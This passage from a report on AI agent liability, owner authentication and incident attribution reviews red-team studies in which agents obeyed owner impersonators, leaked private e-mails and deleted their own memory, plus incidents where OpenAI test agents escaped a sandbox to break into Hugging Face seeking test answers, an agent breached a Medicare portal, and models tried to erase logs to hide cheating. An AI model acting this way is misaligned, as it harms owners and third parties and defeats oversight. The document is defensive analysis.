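Even perfect proof of who authorised an action would not settle who must pay for the harm it caused. The best-known decision on this point concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from the answer stated the opposite, and the airline refused him a refund.

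In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

Later accounts, including Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026), quote the airline as calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity". But it was Rivers who used that phrase, to describe what the airline's argument amounted to. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website.

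The tribunal compensated Moffatt for a careless statement rather than enforcing a promise, although Zhang and Jiang list the case as one where a chatbot committed its owner to refund terms. A company can defend itself against a claim over a careless statement by showing that it took reasonable care.

The decision is also weak evidence about agents. The chatbot answered a question, and nothing in the decision suggests that it could issue a refund or change a booking. The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked and never produced the contract terms it relied on in its defence. The case was a small claim that Moffatt argued without a lawyer.

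A German appeal court has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a cosmetic medicine company's chatbot allegedly described its two doctors as specialists when they were not. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who are the company's managing directors, responsible for the chatbot's statements and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed a further appeal. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, however careful the companies were. *Moffatt* did not impose strict liability, although Rivers did not explain what care would have been enough.

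When an agent acts as well as speaks, US lawyers can draw on several older rules. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. Nearly every state also has a statute under which software can make a binding contract that no human reviewed. Schneier on Security argues instead that the law should treat an AI agent like a human agent of whoever deploys it. Both approaches usually make the deploying company liable, but treating software as an instrument is stricter, because employers can sometimes escape liability when a human employee acts for his own purposes, and a company has no such excuse for its tools.

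Apparent authority may also bind a company when its own conduct leads a customer to believe that an agent can speak for it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that a company's branding and an official customer-service role can create that belief. If the billing agent promised an ordinary customer a $500 credit, the utility might have to honour it. But a customer who obtained the promise by hiding an instruction in an attachment could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on it.

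The appeals court's ruling for Perplexity gives the utility little guidance. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the ruling depended on the shopper's own browser contacting Amazon. The utility's complaints agent would instead contact other companies' websites from a rented server. The EFF reports that the court found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents.

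California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much of the fault was theirs.

Two proposals in Congress address agents directly. The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026, would expose the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when agents hack other systems. The AI AGENT Act would give consumers' agents a duty of loyalty to their users, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability as an open question under that bill, for example when prompt injection manipulates an agent or a software error causes it to act beyond its permission.

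Meanwhile, contracts are shifting some of the risk to business customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated terms make them "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can decide whether the utility may recover its losses from the provider. It does not bind a household that never agreed to it, so one that loses money through the billing agent can still bring a claim against the utility.

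## Can an agent tell its owner from someone else?

An ownership record specifies who may give an agent orders, but orders usually reach the agent as text, and anyone who can write to the agent can claim to be its owner. The fullest evidence on how agents handle such claims comes from Shapira and colleagues. In early 2026, they had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break six working agents.

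### Two weeks with six agents

Each agent had its own e-mail account, files, long-term memory and chat account, and could run commands on its machine. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's instructions named its owner, but no software check stopped it from carrying out a non-owner's request. A non-owner was someone who could write to an agent but had no administrative control over it.

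Doug and Mira did most of what non-owners asked. They ran commands and listed and moved files for people with no connection to their owner, as long as the request did not look harmful. Ash sent one non-owner a list of 124 e-mails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and then the full text of nine others' messages. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private e-mail address in the process.

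In another test, the researchers planted private details in the mailbox that Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in one of the e-mails, but its refusal depended on the wording of the request rather than on who made it. When the same non-owner asked for the whole e-mail, Jarvis sent it with the Social Security number and a bank account number still in it.

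The impersonation case is the most serious. A researcher changed their display name on Discord, the chat service, to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash compared the account's permanent user ID with the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. The ID still didn't match, but this time Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the messages. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, took a new name and gave the impostor administrative access. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same impersonation to make Ash e-mail its entire contact list a false accusation against a named man.

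The agents also refused many requests. One rejected more than 14 variations of a message disguised as a system command, and another refused to forge the sender's address on an e-mail, however the researcher reframed the request. Jarvis had given away private e-mails but refused to alter them in storage. Doug warned Mira that a researcher's requests to both of them looked like manipulation, and Mira stopped complying.

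In one of these refusals, a researcher e-mailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account whether it was really the owner, and a thief would also have said yes. They also turned down every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his account could not have regained control by writing to them.

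### What the experiment can show

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that this kind of failure is possible, and a single successful impersonation proves that it is. It provides very little evidence of how often the failure happens. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team did not try to estimate rates or record every unsuccessful attempt, so the published case does not show how many attempts were made.

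The study also gives no basis for ranking the two models. The display-name impersonation worked on an agent using Kimi, and the stolen-account story failed on two agents using Claude, but these were different attacks. The agent software was at an early stage and had its own faults, and developers have since released newer models.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) turns some of the study's incidents into a repeatable test of eight attacks and measures how many each of 15 models refuses. The models that completed the evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The most expensive model refused only half, so choosing the highest-priced model does not solve the problem. Eight attacks are too few to rank models with similar scores, but the spread is too wide for a defender to assume that any given model will refuse.

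### The ranking of instruction sources

Developers try to solve part of this problem by ranking the sources of an agent's instructions. Chu calls the ranking a principal hierarchy and writes it, from the highest priority to the lowest, as

developer ≻ operator ≻ user ≻ environment

Chu calls the owner the "operator." If a customer's bank statement, which is part of the environment, contains an instruction to ignore the utility's $200 refund limit, the billing agent should keep to the limit. Chu calls it "principal trust inversion" when an agent instead obeys outside text as though it came from someone with authority.

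*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested how well 32 model configurations keep to the ranking across 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asked for something that the standing instructions forbade. In others, a tool returned text meant to change what the agent did for the user.

| | Standing instructions over user | User over tool text |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% |
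| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |

The averages combine outcomes with different risks. Text from tools changed the language or format of an answer about half the time, but models resisted unauthorised tool actions in 78% of cases. A detailed warning about hostile text helped, raising the average for tool text from 63% to 76%.

The last two rows show the models used in the two-week experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every hostile instruction in tool text, yet Doug and Mira, the agents that used that model, still ran commands for strangers. These results are compatible because the ranking orders types of source rather than individual people. The owner and a stranger writing in the same chat may both count as "the user".

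Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace this to how developers build and train models. The usual chat format has one role for the user, so when several people write, the software puts all their messages in that role, each with the sender's name in front. Training then rewards the model for satisfying a single user. The researchers tested 26 models on conversations with several people and told them how much authority each person had. The models still often failed to put the right person first when requests conflicted, and they gave away more private information as conversations went on. An agent facing an impostor has a harder task, because the name on a message may be false.

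Other agents and suppliers don't fit neatly into the ranking either. Chu gives a peer agent only the trust that its role requires. For example, the payment processor's agent may report that a refund has gone through, but it has no authority to tell the billing agent to issue another.

### Harm that depends on the owner

Even if an agent knew exactly who was speaking, it might not know which actions would harm its owner. Zhang and Jiang argue that nobody can judge this from the action alone:

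∃ *c*, *O*₁, *O*₂ : Harmful(*c*, *O*₁) ∧ ¬Harmful(*c*, *O*₂)

The same action can harm one owner and not another. For example, sending customer records to an outside accounting firm is routine if the company has hired the firm, but a leak if it hasn't. To tell the difference, a monitor needs information about what the owner controls, whom the owner trusts with each resource, and which actions the owner allows without confirmation.

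They sort harm to owners into eight categories. The last column gives the share of harmful actions that their monitoring software, Nous, caught on their own benchmark.

| Category | Example for the billing agent | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | It reveals the key to the billing database | 100% |
| Infrastructure exposure | It describes the utility's internal network to an outsider | 100% |
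| Privacy exposure | It sends a customer's bank statement to a stranger | 100% |
| Inner circle leak | It tells a supplier about a confidential merger | 89% |
| Unauthorised autonomy | It issues a refund that needed a manager's approval | 70% |
| Asset destruction | It deletes the refund log | 64% |
| Exfiltration via tools | It hides customer data in an ordinary e-mail | 57% |
| Hijacking | An outsider gains lasting control of it | 93% |

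Nous inspects what an agent is about to do. It applies fixed rules first, then uses a language model, and finally checks files and sequences of actions for signs of an attack. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of general crimes such as fraud and harassment, it caught all 176 harmful cases and blocked none of the 176 harmless ones. On AgentDojo, which tests attacks that use hidden instructions to turn an agent against the person it works for, it caught 4 of 27 cases. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 6% to 33%.

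A second experiment by Zhang and Jiang suggests that harm to owners is not much harder to detect than ordinary crime. They asked a general-purpose language model, with no special preparation, whether each action might harm the user. It detected 62.7% of the harmful cases on AgentHarm and 59.3% on AgentDojo, a gap of 3.4 percentage points. The large gap for Nous seems to come from its fixed rules, which its developers had derived from the tools in AgentHarm. Those rules covered running scripts and reading files, but not sending money.

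The general model's 59.3% probably overstates its ability, though, because on AgentDojo it was given a description of the attacker's goal, while Nous was given the tool call itself. "Send the user's savings to the attacker" is much easier to recognise as harmful than a payment to an unfamiliar account number. The general model also flagged 16% of the harmless cases on AgentHarm, so a company using it would have many false alarms to review.

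The third set of results comes from the same benchmark as the table, with 300 harmful and 150 harmless scenarios. Nous caught 75.3% of the harmful scenarios without its final check and 85.3% with it. It wrongly blocked 3.3% of the harmless ones in both cases.

Those figures are weak evidence of how Nous would do against new attacks. The benchmark's author wrote it after tuning Nous, labelled every scenario alone and held back no cases for a final test. Someone who writes both the checks and the tests will tend to have the same attacks in mind for both, and the results are consistent with this. All 30 extra detections came from one category, hijacking, where the detection rate rose from 43% to 93%. On AgentDojo, which other researchers built, the same final check caught nothing extra. Zhang and Jiang describe their benchmark as diagnostic, not as validation, and a defender choosing a monitor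 should give more weight to the result of 4 out of 27.

Giving the monitor more context may not fix this. In a pilot with 12 AgentDojo tasks, Nous caught only about one in twelve when given the user's goal as plain text. The sample is too small to show that the extra text made things worse. One proposed explanation is that the monitor needs to compare the goal with the action explicitly, as a bank clerk would compare a payment slip with the customer's letter.

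### Tests on newer models

Several groups have tested newer models since the summer, although none repeated the two-week experiment. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five replied that they could not verify this. The researchers then asked each model to check the claim by questioning the user. Claude refused. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that good answers would show knowledge rather than identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and the older Llama 3.2 each wrote a test, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer.

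This is the same circular reasoning that Doug and Mira used, since nothing from outside the conversation confirmed the claim. The damage was limited, as Qwen and Mistral both wrote that the new status gave the user no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal secrets. But the models had no tools to misuse in this test. An agent that saved "this user is a developer" to its memory could carry the mistake into a later conversation where it had tools.

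Agents can recognise their owners more reliably when they check data that the user cannot edit. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, a 2026 study of a personal agent in friends' group chats, describes a friend who posed as the agent's owner and tried several kinds of persuasion. The agent identified the impostor from the message's metadata. This is one incident, but Ash also caught its impostor when it checked the account ID and missed the same person when it did not.

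Shared voice assistants have a further weakness, because the software often accepts the agent's own statement about who is asking. In *μ-Bench* (2026), between 22% and 72% of conversations involving tools, depending on the test, included at least one action that the speaker had not requested or had no right to request. Many of these conversations still ended with the right result, so a company that checks only results would miss the problem.

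Agents also overstep their authority when it is clear who is in charge. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on 286 tasks. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and the agent posted the user's private code on a public forum. The agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference (19.3% with little reasoning and 19.1% with a lot).

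The researchers built the tasks from 44 real incidents in which agents had overstepped, and deliberately left the forbidden action possible, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for ordinary work. The comparisons between conditions are more useful. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under everyday pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction. Security training may have taught models to spot attacks better than to respect limits.

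Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software and the type of task. It does not prove that asking reduced overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask.

### What to check outside the model

None of these tests gives a defender a reason to rely on the model to recognise its owner. An impostor who can keep trying will eventually get past a model that refuses nine times out of ten. The defender can instead use ordinary software to determine who is speaking and what that person may do.

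Kodathala built a gateway that does this on a separate computer:

1. The user's device signs each message with a secret key. The signature also covers the time and a number that works only once, so nobody can reuse an old message.
2. The gateway verifies the signature and records which user is active in the conversation.
3. When the agent wants to use a tool, the gateway checks whether that user's role allows the action, including details such as the recipient or the file.
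4. The gateway allows or refuses the action and logs the decision.

Claiming to be the owner in a message has no effect, because the gateway takes the sender's identity from the signature. With the gateway in place, none of the eight attacks succeeded with any of the 15 models. This result mostly follows from the design, since the attackers lacked the owner's key. The gateway also blocked all nine incidents from the two-week experiment that it was meant to cover. Similar rules without the identity check blocked four, so blocking the other five depended on identifying the sender. Kodathala wrote the rules with these incidents in view, which weakens the evidence in the same way as with the Owner-Harm benchmark. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, which he did not write, the gateway blocked all seven harmful actions that the agents attempted, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

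Anywhere Gas and Electric could apply the same principle without buying a new product:

| Question | What should decide it | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this message? | The signed-in session or permanent account ID, checked for every message | Ash accepting a display name in a new channel |
| May this person request this action? | Permission rules that the agent cannot edit | Doug and Mira running commands for strangers |
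| Whose data may the tool return? | A token limited to that person's account | Jarvis forwarding its owner's private e-mail |
| Who may change the agent's instructions or owner? | An administrator's login, outside the chat | Ash giving an impostor administrative access |

The last row makes the billing agent's job much easier. If the head of billing gives it orders only through an administration page, the agent never has to recognise its owner in a chat, and it can treat anyone in a chat who claims to be the head of billing as a customer. A personal assistant is harder to protect because its owner normally gives it orders by chat, so its software has to check the account behind each message. In both cases, an owner who loses access needs a way to regain it without having to persuade the agent, such as calling the shutdown contact in the ownership record.

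These checks work only if the agent cannot bypass them. When Kodathala tested two kinds of agent software with their built-in tools still switched on, the model used those tools and bypassed the gateway every time. The checks also don't prevent harm within a person's own authority, such as when a hidden instruction makes the agent close a customer's account using her own valid token. To prevent that, the utility still needs an approval step, which ordinary code should trigger whether or not the model flags the action as needing approval.

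## How can a harmful action be traced to an agent's owner?

Anywhere Gas and Electric's records can show who asked its agents for each action, but an outsider harmed by one of the agents cannot see those records. Suppose the utility's complaints agent decides that a meter supplier is too slow and sends it 400 chat messages an hour, from an account that does not carry the utility's name. The supplier sees the messages, the account and perhaps a network address. The model's provider has a record of every model call and of the utility's account, but it cannot see that the agent sent the model's text to a supplier.

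Attribution means linking an observed action to the agent, the account and the owner behind it. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution fails because the evidence is split among several companies. They do not think agents are more anonymous than people, and they accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, network logs and payments. But they worry that each case requires these companies to cooperate, while agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

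### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the public statement by OpenAI (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published later show what each company knew:

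| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 7 July | No sign of an intrusion yet | Alerts reveal agents misusing an internal service; staff first let the test continue, then take the service offline, and tests resume on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into its production systems; it detects them early in the week of 13 July | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
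| 16 July | Announces that an autonomous agent system broke in, but does not know which model it used | Has not connected the intrusion with its own tests |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | Still does not know the source | A new alert shows unusual activity in its research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and makes contact |
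| 21 July | Is working with OpenAI on the investigation | Discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI was both the provider and the owner, so one company held the model records and controlled the agents' environment. OpenAI and Hugging Face still needed a week after the intrusion ended to connect their investigations. They did so by comparing the credentials, an account on another company's storage service, and the name of an OpenAI server that had appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. Neither company says when Hugging Face first noticed that name. Hugging Face had at least one lead pointing to OpenAI, but no standard way to turn such leads into a request that the right company would act on.

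Better tracing would not have removed all of the delay. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June, its responders linked suspicious activity to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.

Hugging Face was much quicker at working out what the agents had done. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that it says would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's attack logs from an attack. It then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. A defender should choose and test such a model before an incident.

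### The Medicare breach

In the second case, OpenAI knew its own agent was responsible, but the affected service did not know anything had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

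OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. It e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail.

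The e-mail came 83 days after the breach, and at least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI had documented it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Checking the facts is a good reason to delay a public announcement, but a weaker one for not warning the agency whose server was still vulnerable. The government's own nine days also show that a notice needs to reach someone who can act on it.

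### A marker in the text the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to join the two halves of the evidence when a victim knows something is wrong. Their protocol has five parties. The *provider* hosts the model and logs each call's input, output, time, session and account. The *owner* runs the *agent* and holds the account. The *victim* reports the harm to an *authority*, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, which may ask providers to search their logs.

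For the complaints agent, it could work like this:

1. The supplier reports the flood of messages to the chat platform, whose abuse team acts as the authority.
2. The abuse team replies to the agent with a message that contains an invented reference code, and notes the time.
3. The agent's software passes the reply to the model, so the code enters the provider's log.
4. The abuse team sends the code and a short time window to each participating provider.
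5. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. The one with a match finds the utility's account. It can warn the utility or suspend the account, or release the account details through a legal process.

When an agent does not accept messages, the authority must leave the marker where it expects the agent to go next, such as in a file or on a web page, and record when something reads it. If the agent goes elsewhere, the search finds nothing.

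An invented code works well when the owner is not trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model's input. Some codes did not reach it, because an agent's software may summarise a page before the model sees it. When a language model wrote the summary, every type of visible marker plotted in the paper stayed in the summary more than 60% of the time.

An owner who wants to avoid attribution can have software reword everything the agent reads, which destroys exact codes. For this situation, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary features, such as a writer's tone or a page's layout. The authority starts with a list of *n* features and secretly chooses a set *K* of *k* features to put in the text. If *F* is the set of listed features that the provider's software detects in a session, the session matches when

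|*F* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*

where *m* is a threshold set in advance. No single feature identifies anyone, but a list of 30 offers 142,506 different sets of five.

The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages and an agent solving hacking exercises. In each case they used five features:

| Setting | Threshold | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewording aimed at the listed features | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
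|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most for anyone who might be wrongly accused. If 100,000 conversations were active during the search window, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 1,500 false matches alongside the real one. A stricter setting, with six of nine features, reduced the error rate to 0.2%, but it would still produce about 200 false matches and found only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list for staff to review, and nobody should treat it as an identification.

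They also argue that hiding forces an owner to discard many sessions. An owner who knows the whole list but not the secret choice can discard every session in which |*F*| ≥ *m*. In the tests, this removed 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of hacking sessions. A business could not work that way, though a scammer who sends messages almost for free might accept the loss.

The evidence on targeted rewording is less complete. With nine features, rewording removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in conversations, and the search still found 85% of the marked conversations. With five features, rewording hid about four in five marked conversations, but the researchers did not measure how many names and numbers were lost. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The error rate for hacking exercises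 comes from only 150 sessions.

### What the search depends on

The protocol works only if the agent uses a hosted model. If the owner runs a downloaded model on their own computers, there is no provider to ask. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether its intruder had done this. The provider must also have kept its logs, linked each session to an account, and agreed to search. If the right provider refuses, a search for a combination of features may still return false matches from other providers.

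Timing is another constraint, because Hugging Face would have needed markers in place before the weekend of the intrusion. OpenAI would also have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions. However, an exact search can sometimes work without markers placed in advance, because any passage the agent has read can serve as a marker if it is long and unusual enough. The supplier should therefore save its replies to the complaints agent, with the time of each.

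A correct match identifies an account, which may not belong to the person responsible. A thief may be using someone else's key, or an attacker may have misled the agent through prompt injection. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used login details that other people had accidentally exposed online, so an investigator who stopped at the account names would have accused those people. If the utility runs all its agents on one provider account, an investigator also needs the utility's own logs to tell which agent sent the messages.

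### Identity declared in advance and logs kept afterwards

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an ID linked to information that the people dealing with it could look up. An investigator could learn whom to contact, and a victim could find out who can shut the system down. Ramil and colleagues would go further by tying each agent's actions to a responsible person and committing collateral in advance. They argue that settling disputes afterwards is too slow when a single transaction can empty a shared fund.

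| Method | What must exist beforehand | Does it work if the owner hides? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared ID | An ID that the agent presents, and a record of who answers for it | No | The agent's identity, each time it presents the ID |
| Marker search | The provider's logs and an authority it accepts | Sometimes | Possible accounts, when an authority asks |
| Tamper-evident log | A log that the agent cannot edit | Only if someone else holds a copy | What the agent did, to anyone allowed to read the log |

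A declared ID would solve the supplier's problem, because the supplier could immediately call the utility's shutdown contact. It would have helped Hugging Face little, because agents that break out of a test and use other people's credentials have no reason to present their own ID. The marker search is therefore a fallback for agents that present no ID or a false one.

Tamper-evident logs, such as the chain of hashed entries in Nguyen and Husain's design, help to establish what happened once the owner is known. But someone who controls the whole log and its signing key can change an entry and rebuild the chain. The utility can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, although hashes can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

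### What the log must hold

Suppose the billing agent starts a helper that checks one refund and shuts down after 40 seconds. Nobody can question or inspect the helper afterwards, so the log has to contain whatever an investigator will need:

| Log entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A unique ID for this instance, its start and end times, and the agent that started it | Which of several identical copies acted |
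| The owner, the provider account and the name of the credential, but not the secret key | Who can stop it and what access to cancel |
| The principal and the permission they gave | Whether anyone authorised the action |
| The model version the provider reported, a hash of the instructions, and the available tools | What was running |
| The text sent to and from the model, with the provider's reference for each call | Where to look in the provider's log |
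| Every tool request and result, including refused requests | What it did and what it tried to do |
| The destination and reference number of each outside request | Where to look in the affected service's log |
| Approvals, notes saved to memory and work passed to other agents | Who agreed, and which effects outlast the helper |

Each entry also needs a time from a reliable clock. The two sets of reference numbers link records that different companies hold. Hugging Face had to make that link by hand. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days from logs on a sandbox the agent had used, then matched them to its own platform's logs.

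The agent must not be able to edit the log. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating.

The owner must also keep the log long enough. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so a company that deleted its records after 30 days could have missed it. But the full text of the billing agent's calls includes customers' bank statements, so the utility could delete that text after 90 days, unless an investigation has begun, and keep times, reference numbers and hashes for a year. The utility can't recover deleted text from a hash, but it can use the hash to check whether a copy from the customer or the provider is genuine.

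### Accountability against privacy

A system that can trace a harassing agent to its owner can also trace harmless agents. If an authority put a marker on a web page about a protest, it could ask providers whose agents had read the page. Those agents' owners might only have asked for a summary of the news. Searching for combinations of features also means running software over every customer's session from the period being searched, even though the authority never sees those sessions.

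Chocron and colleagues propose that the provider run the search internally, accept requests only from authorised parties and record each request for audit. They also want each match reviewed before anyone acts on it. These safeguards would limit casual misuse, but they depend on the rules for who counts as authorised, and a government that wants to identify its critics may well authorise itself.

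The marker search still has a privacy advantage over a permanent ID, because it reveals nothing until someone makes a request. A sensible rule is to require stronger evidence for actions that are harder to undo. A provider could briefly slow down an account after one exact match, since a mistake would do the owner little harm. Before revealing a name, it should require a legal order and a second piece of evidence, such as matching times in the victim's log. The owner should also have a chance to respond, unless a court has a reason to delay this.

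### What the NIST guidance offers victims

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy agents can use them too.

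National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what the agencies ask of these organisations. Before a run starts, they should assess the risks, restrict the agent's access and make sure they can stop it quickly. During an incident, they should shut down the affected agents, cancel any credentials those agents reached, and preserve time-stamped logs, including rejected actions. They should not restart until they have verified that their controls work.

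The agencies ask organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. National Law Review's summary mentions no deadline for notifying victims. The agencies also recommend channels for outsiders to report problems, but these help only victims who already know which company to contact.

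The guidance also defines its main kind of incident as something the agent did without instruction, and it counts prompt injection as an instruction. If a hidden sentence in an attachment led the billing agent to leak a customer's bank statement, the leak would fall outside that definition, even though it would harm the customer as much as an uninstructed leak.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), a TechRadar opinion article published on 3 December, criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed. The criticism is fair for a victim who does not know whose agent caused the harm. But the guidance's practices would have covered both of the 2026 incidents once OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and the duty to share transcripts would be valuable if companies followed it.

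MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident guide, possibly adding a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended harm. NIST will also examine how companies should log AI activity and share evidence.

In the meantime, the utility can write a notification rule into its contracts with the model's provider and the payment processor. Each company would name a contact who answers at any hour, and would warn the others within 72 hours of finding evidence that an agent had harmed them, even if its investigation was unfinished. Under that rule, Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 15 August instead of 10 September.

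## Which threats belong in the profile, and in how much detail?

A notification clause helps only after an agent has harmed someone. To choose protections beforehand, Anywhere Gas and Electric needs a threat profile, which is a written list of what could go wrong. Each entry is a threat statement specific enough to act on, with five parts: the source of the harm, the source's access, the asset it reaches, the property the asset loses, and the consequence for whoever depends on the asset.

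These parts differ slightly from the five properties in OCTAVE-S because they leave out motive and split "outcome" into two fields, the property lost and the consequence. For example, a wrong language preference in the billing agent's notes and a wrong refund limit in its instructions are both modifications, but only the wrong limit costs anyone money.

### From a worry to a statement

People usually raise threats in a form that nobody can act on. Here are three such worries, rewritten:

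| Worry | Source | Access | Asset | Property lost | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone will hack the billing agent" | An outsider posing as a customer | Can attach files to a message | The refund rules the agent follows | Integrity | The agent pays refunds that the utility does not owe |
| "Nobody knows whose agent that is" | A manager who forgets to update the register | Can edit ownership records | The complaints agent's ownership record | Integrity | Alerts go to a closed mailbox while a faulty agent keeps running |
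| "The AI might go rogue" | The complaints agent, trying to get faster replies | Can send unlimited chat messages | The attention of a supplier's support staff | Availability | The supplier's other customers wait for help |

Each rewritten entry suggests a specific protection, whereas the original worries suggest little beyond buying a security product. The utility could replace attachments with a form of fixed choices, compare the register with the staff list every month, and cap the number of messages the complaints agent sends in an hour.

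None of the statements explains how the harm would happen. If the profile described one particular wording of a hidden instruction, a reader might think that blocking those words had removed the threat.

A statement should also cover only one asset. In a scenario from ASD, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The log attributes these actions to the trusted agent. This scenario needs at least three statements, covering the money, the contracts and the accuracy of the log, because a payment limit would protect only the money. If the company had a single entry called "compromised procurement agent", it might consider the matter closed once it had set the payment limit.

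### Five sources of harm

The source field should name whoever or whatever a protection has to stop or correct.

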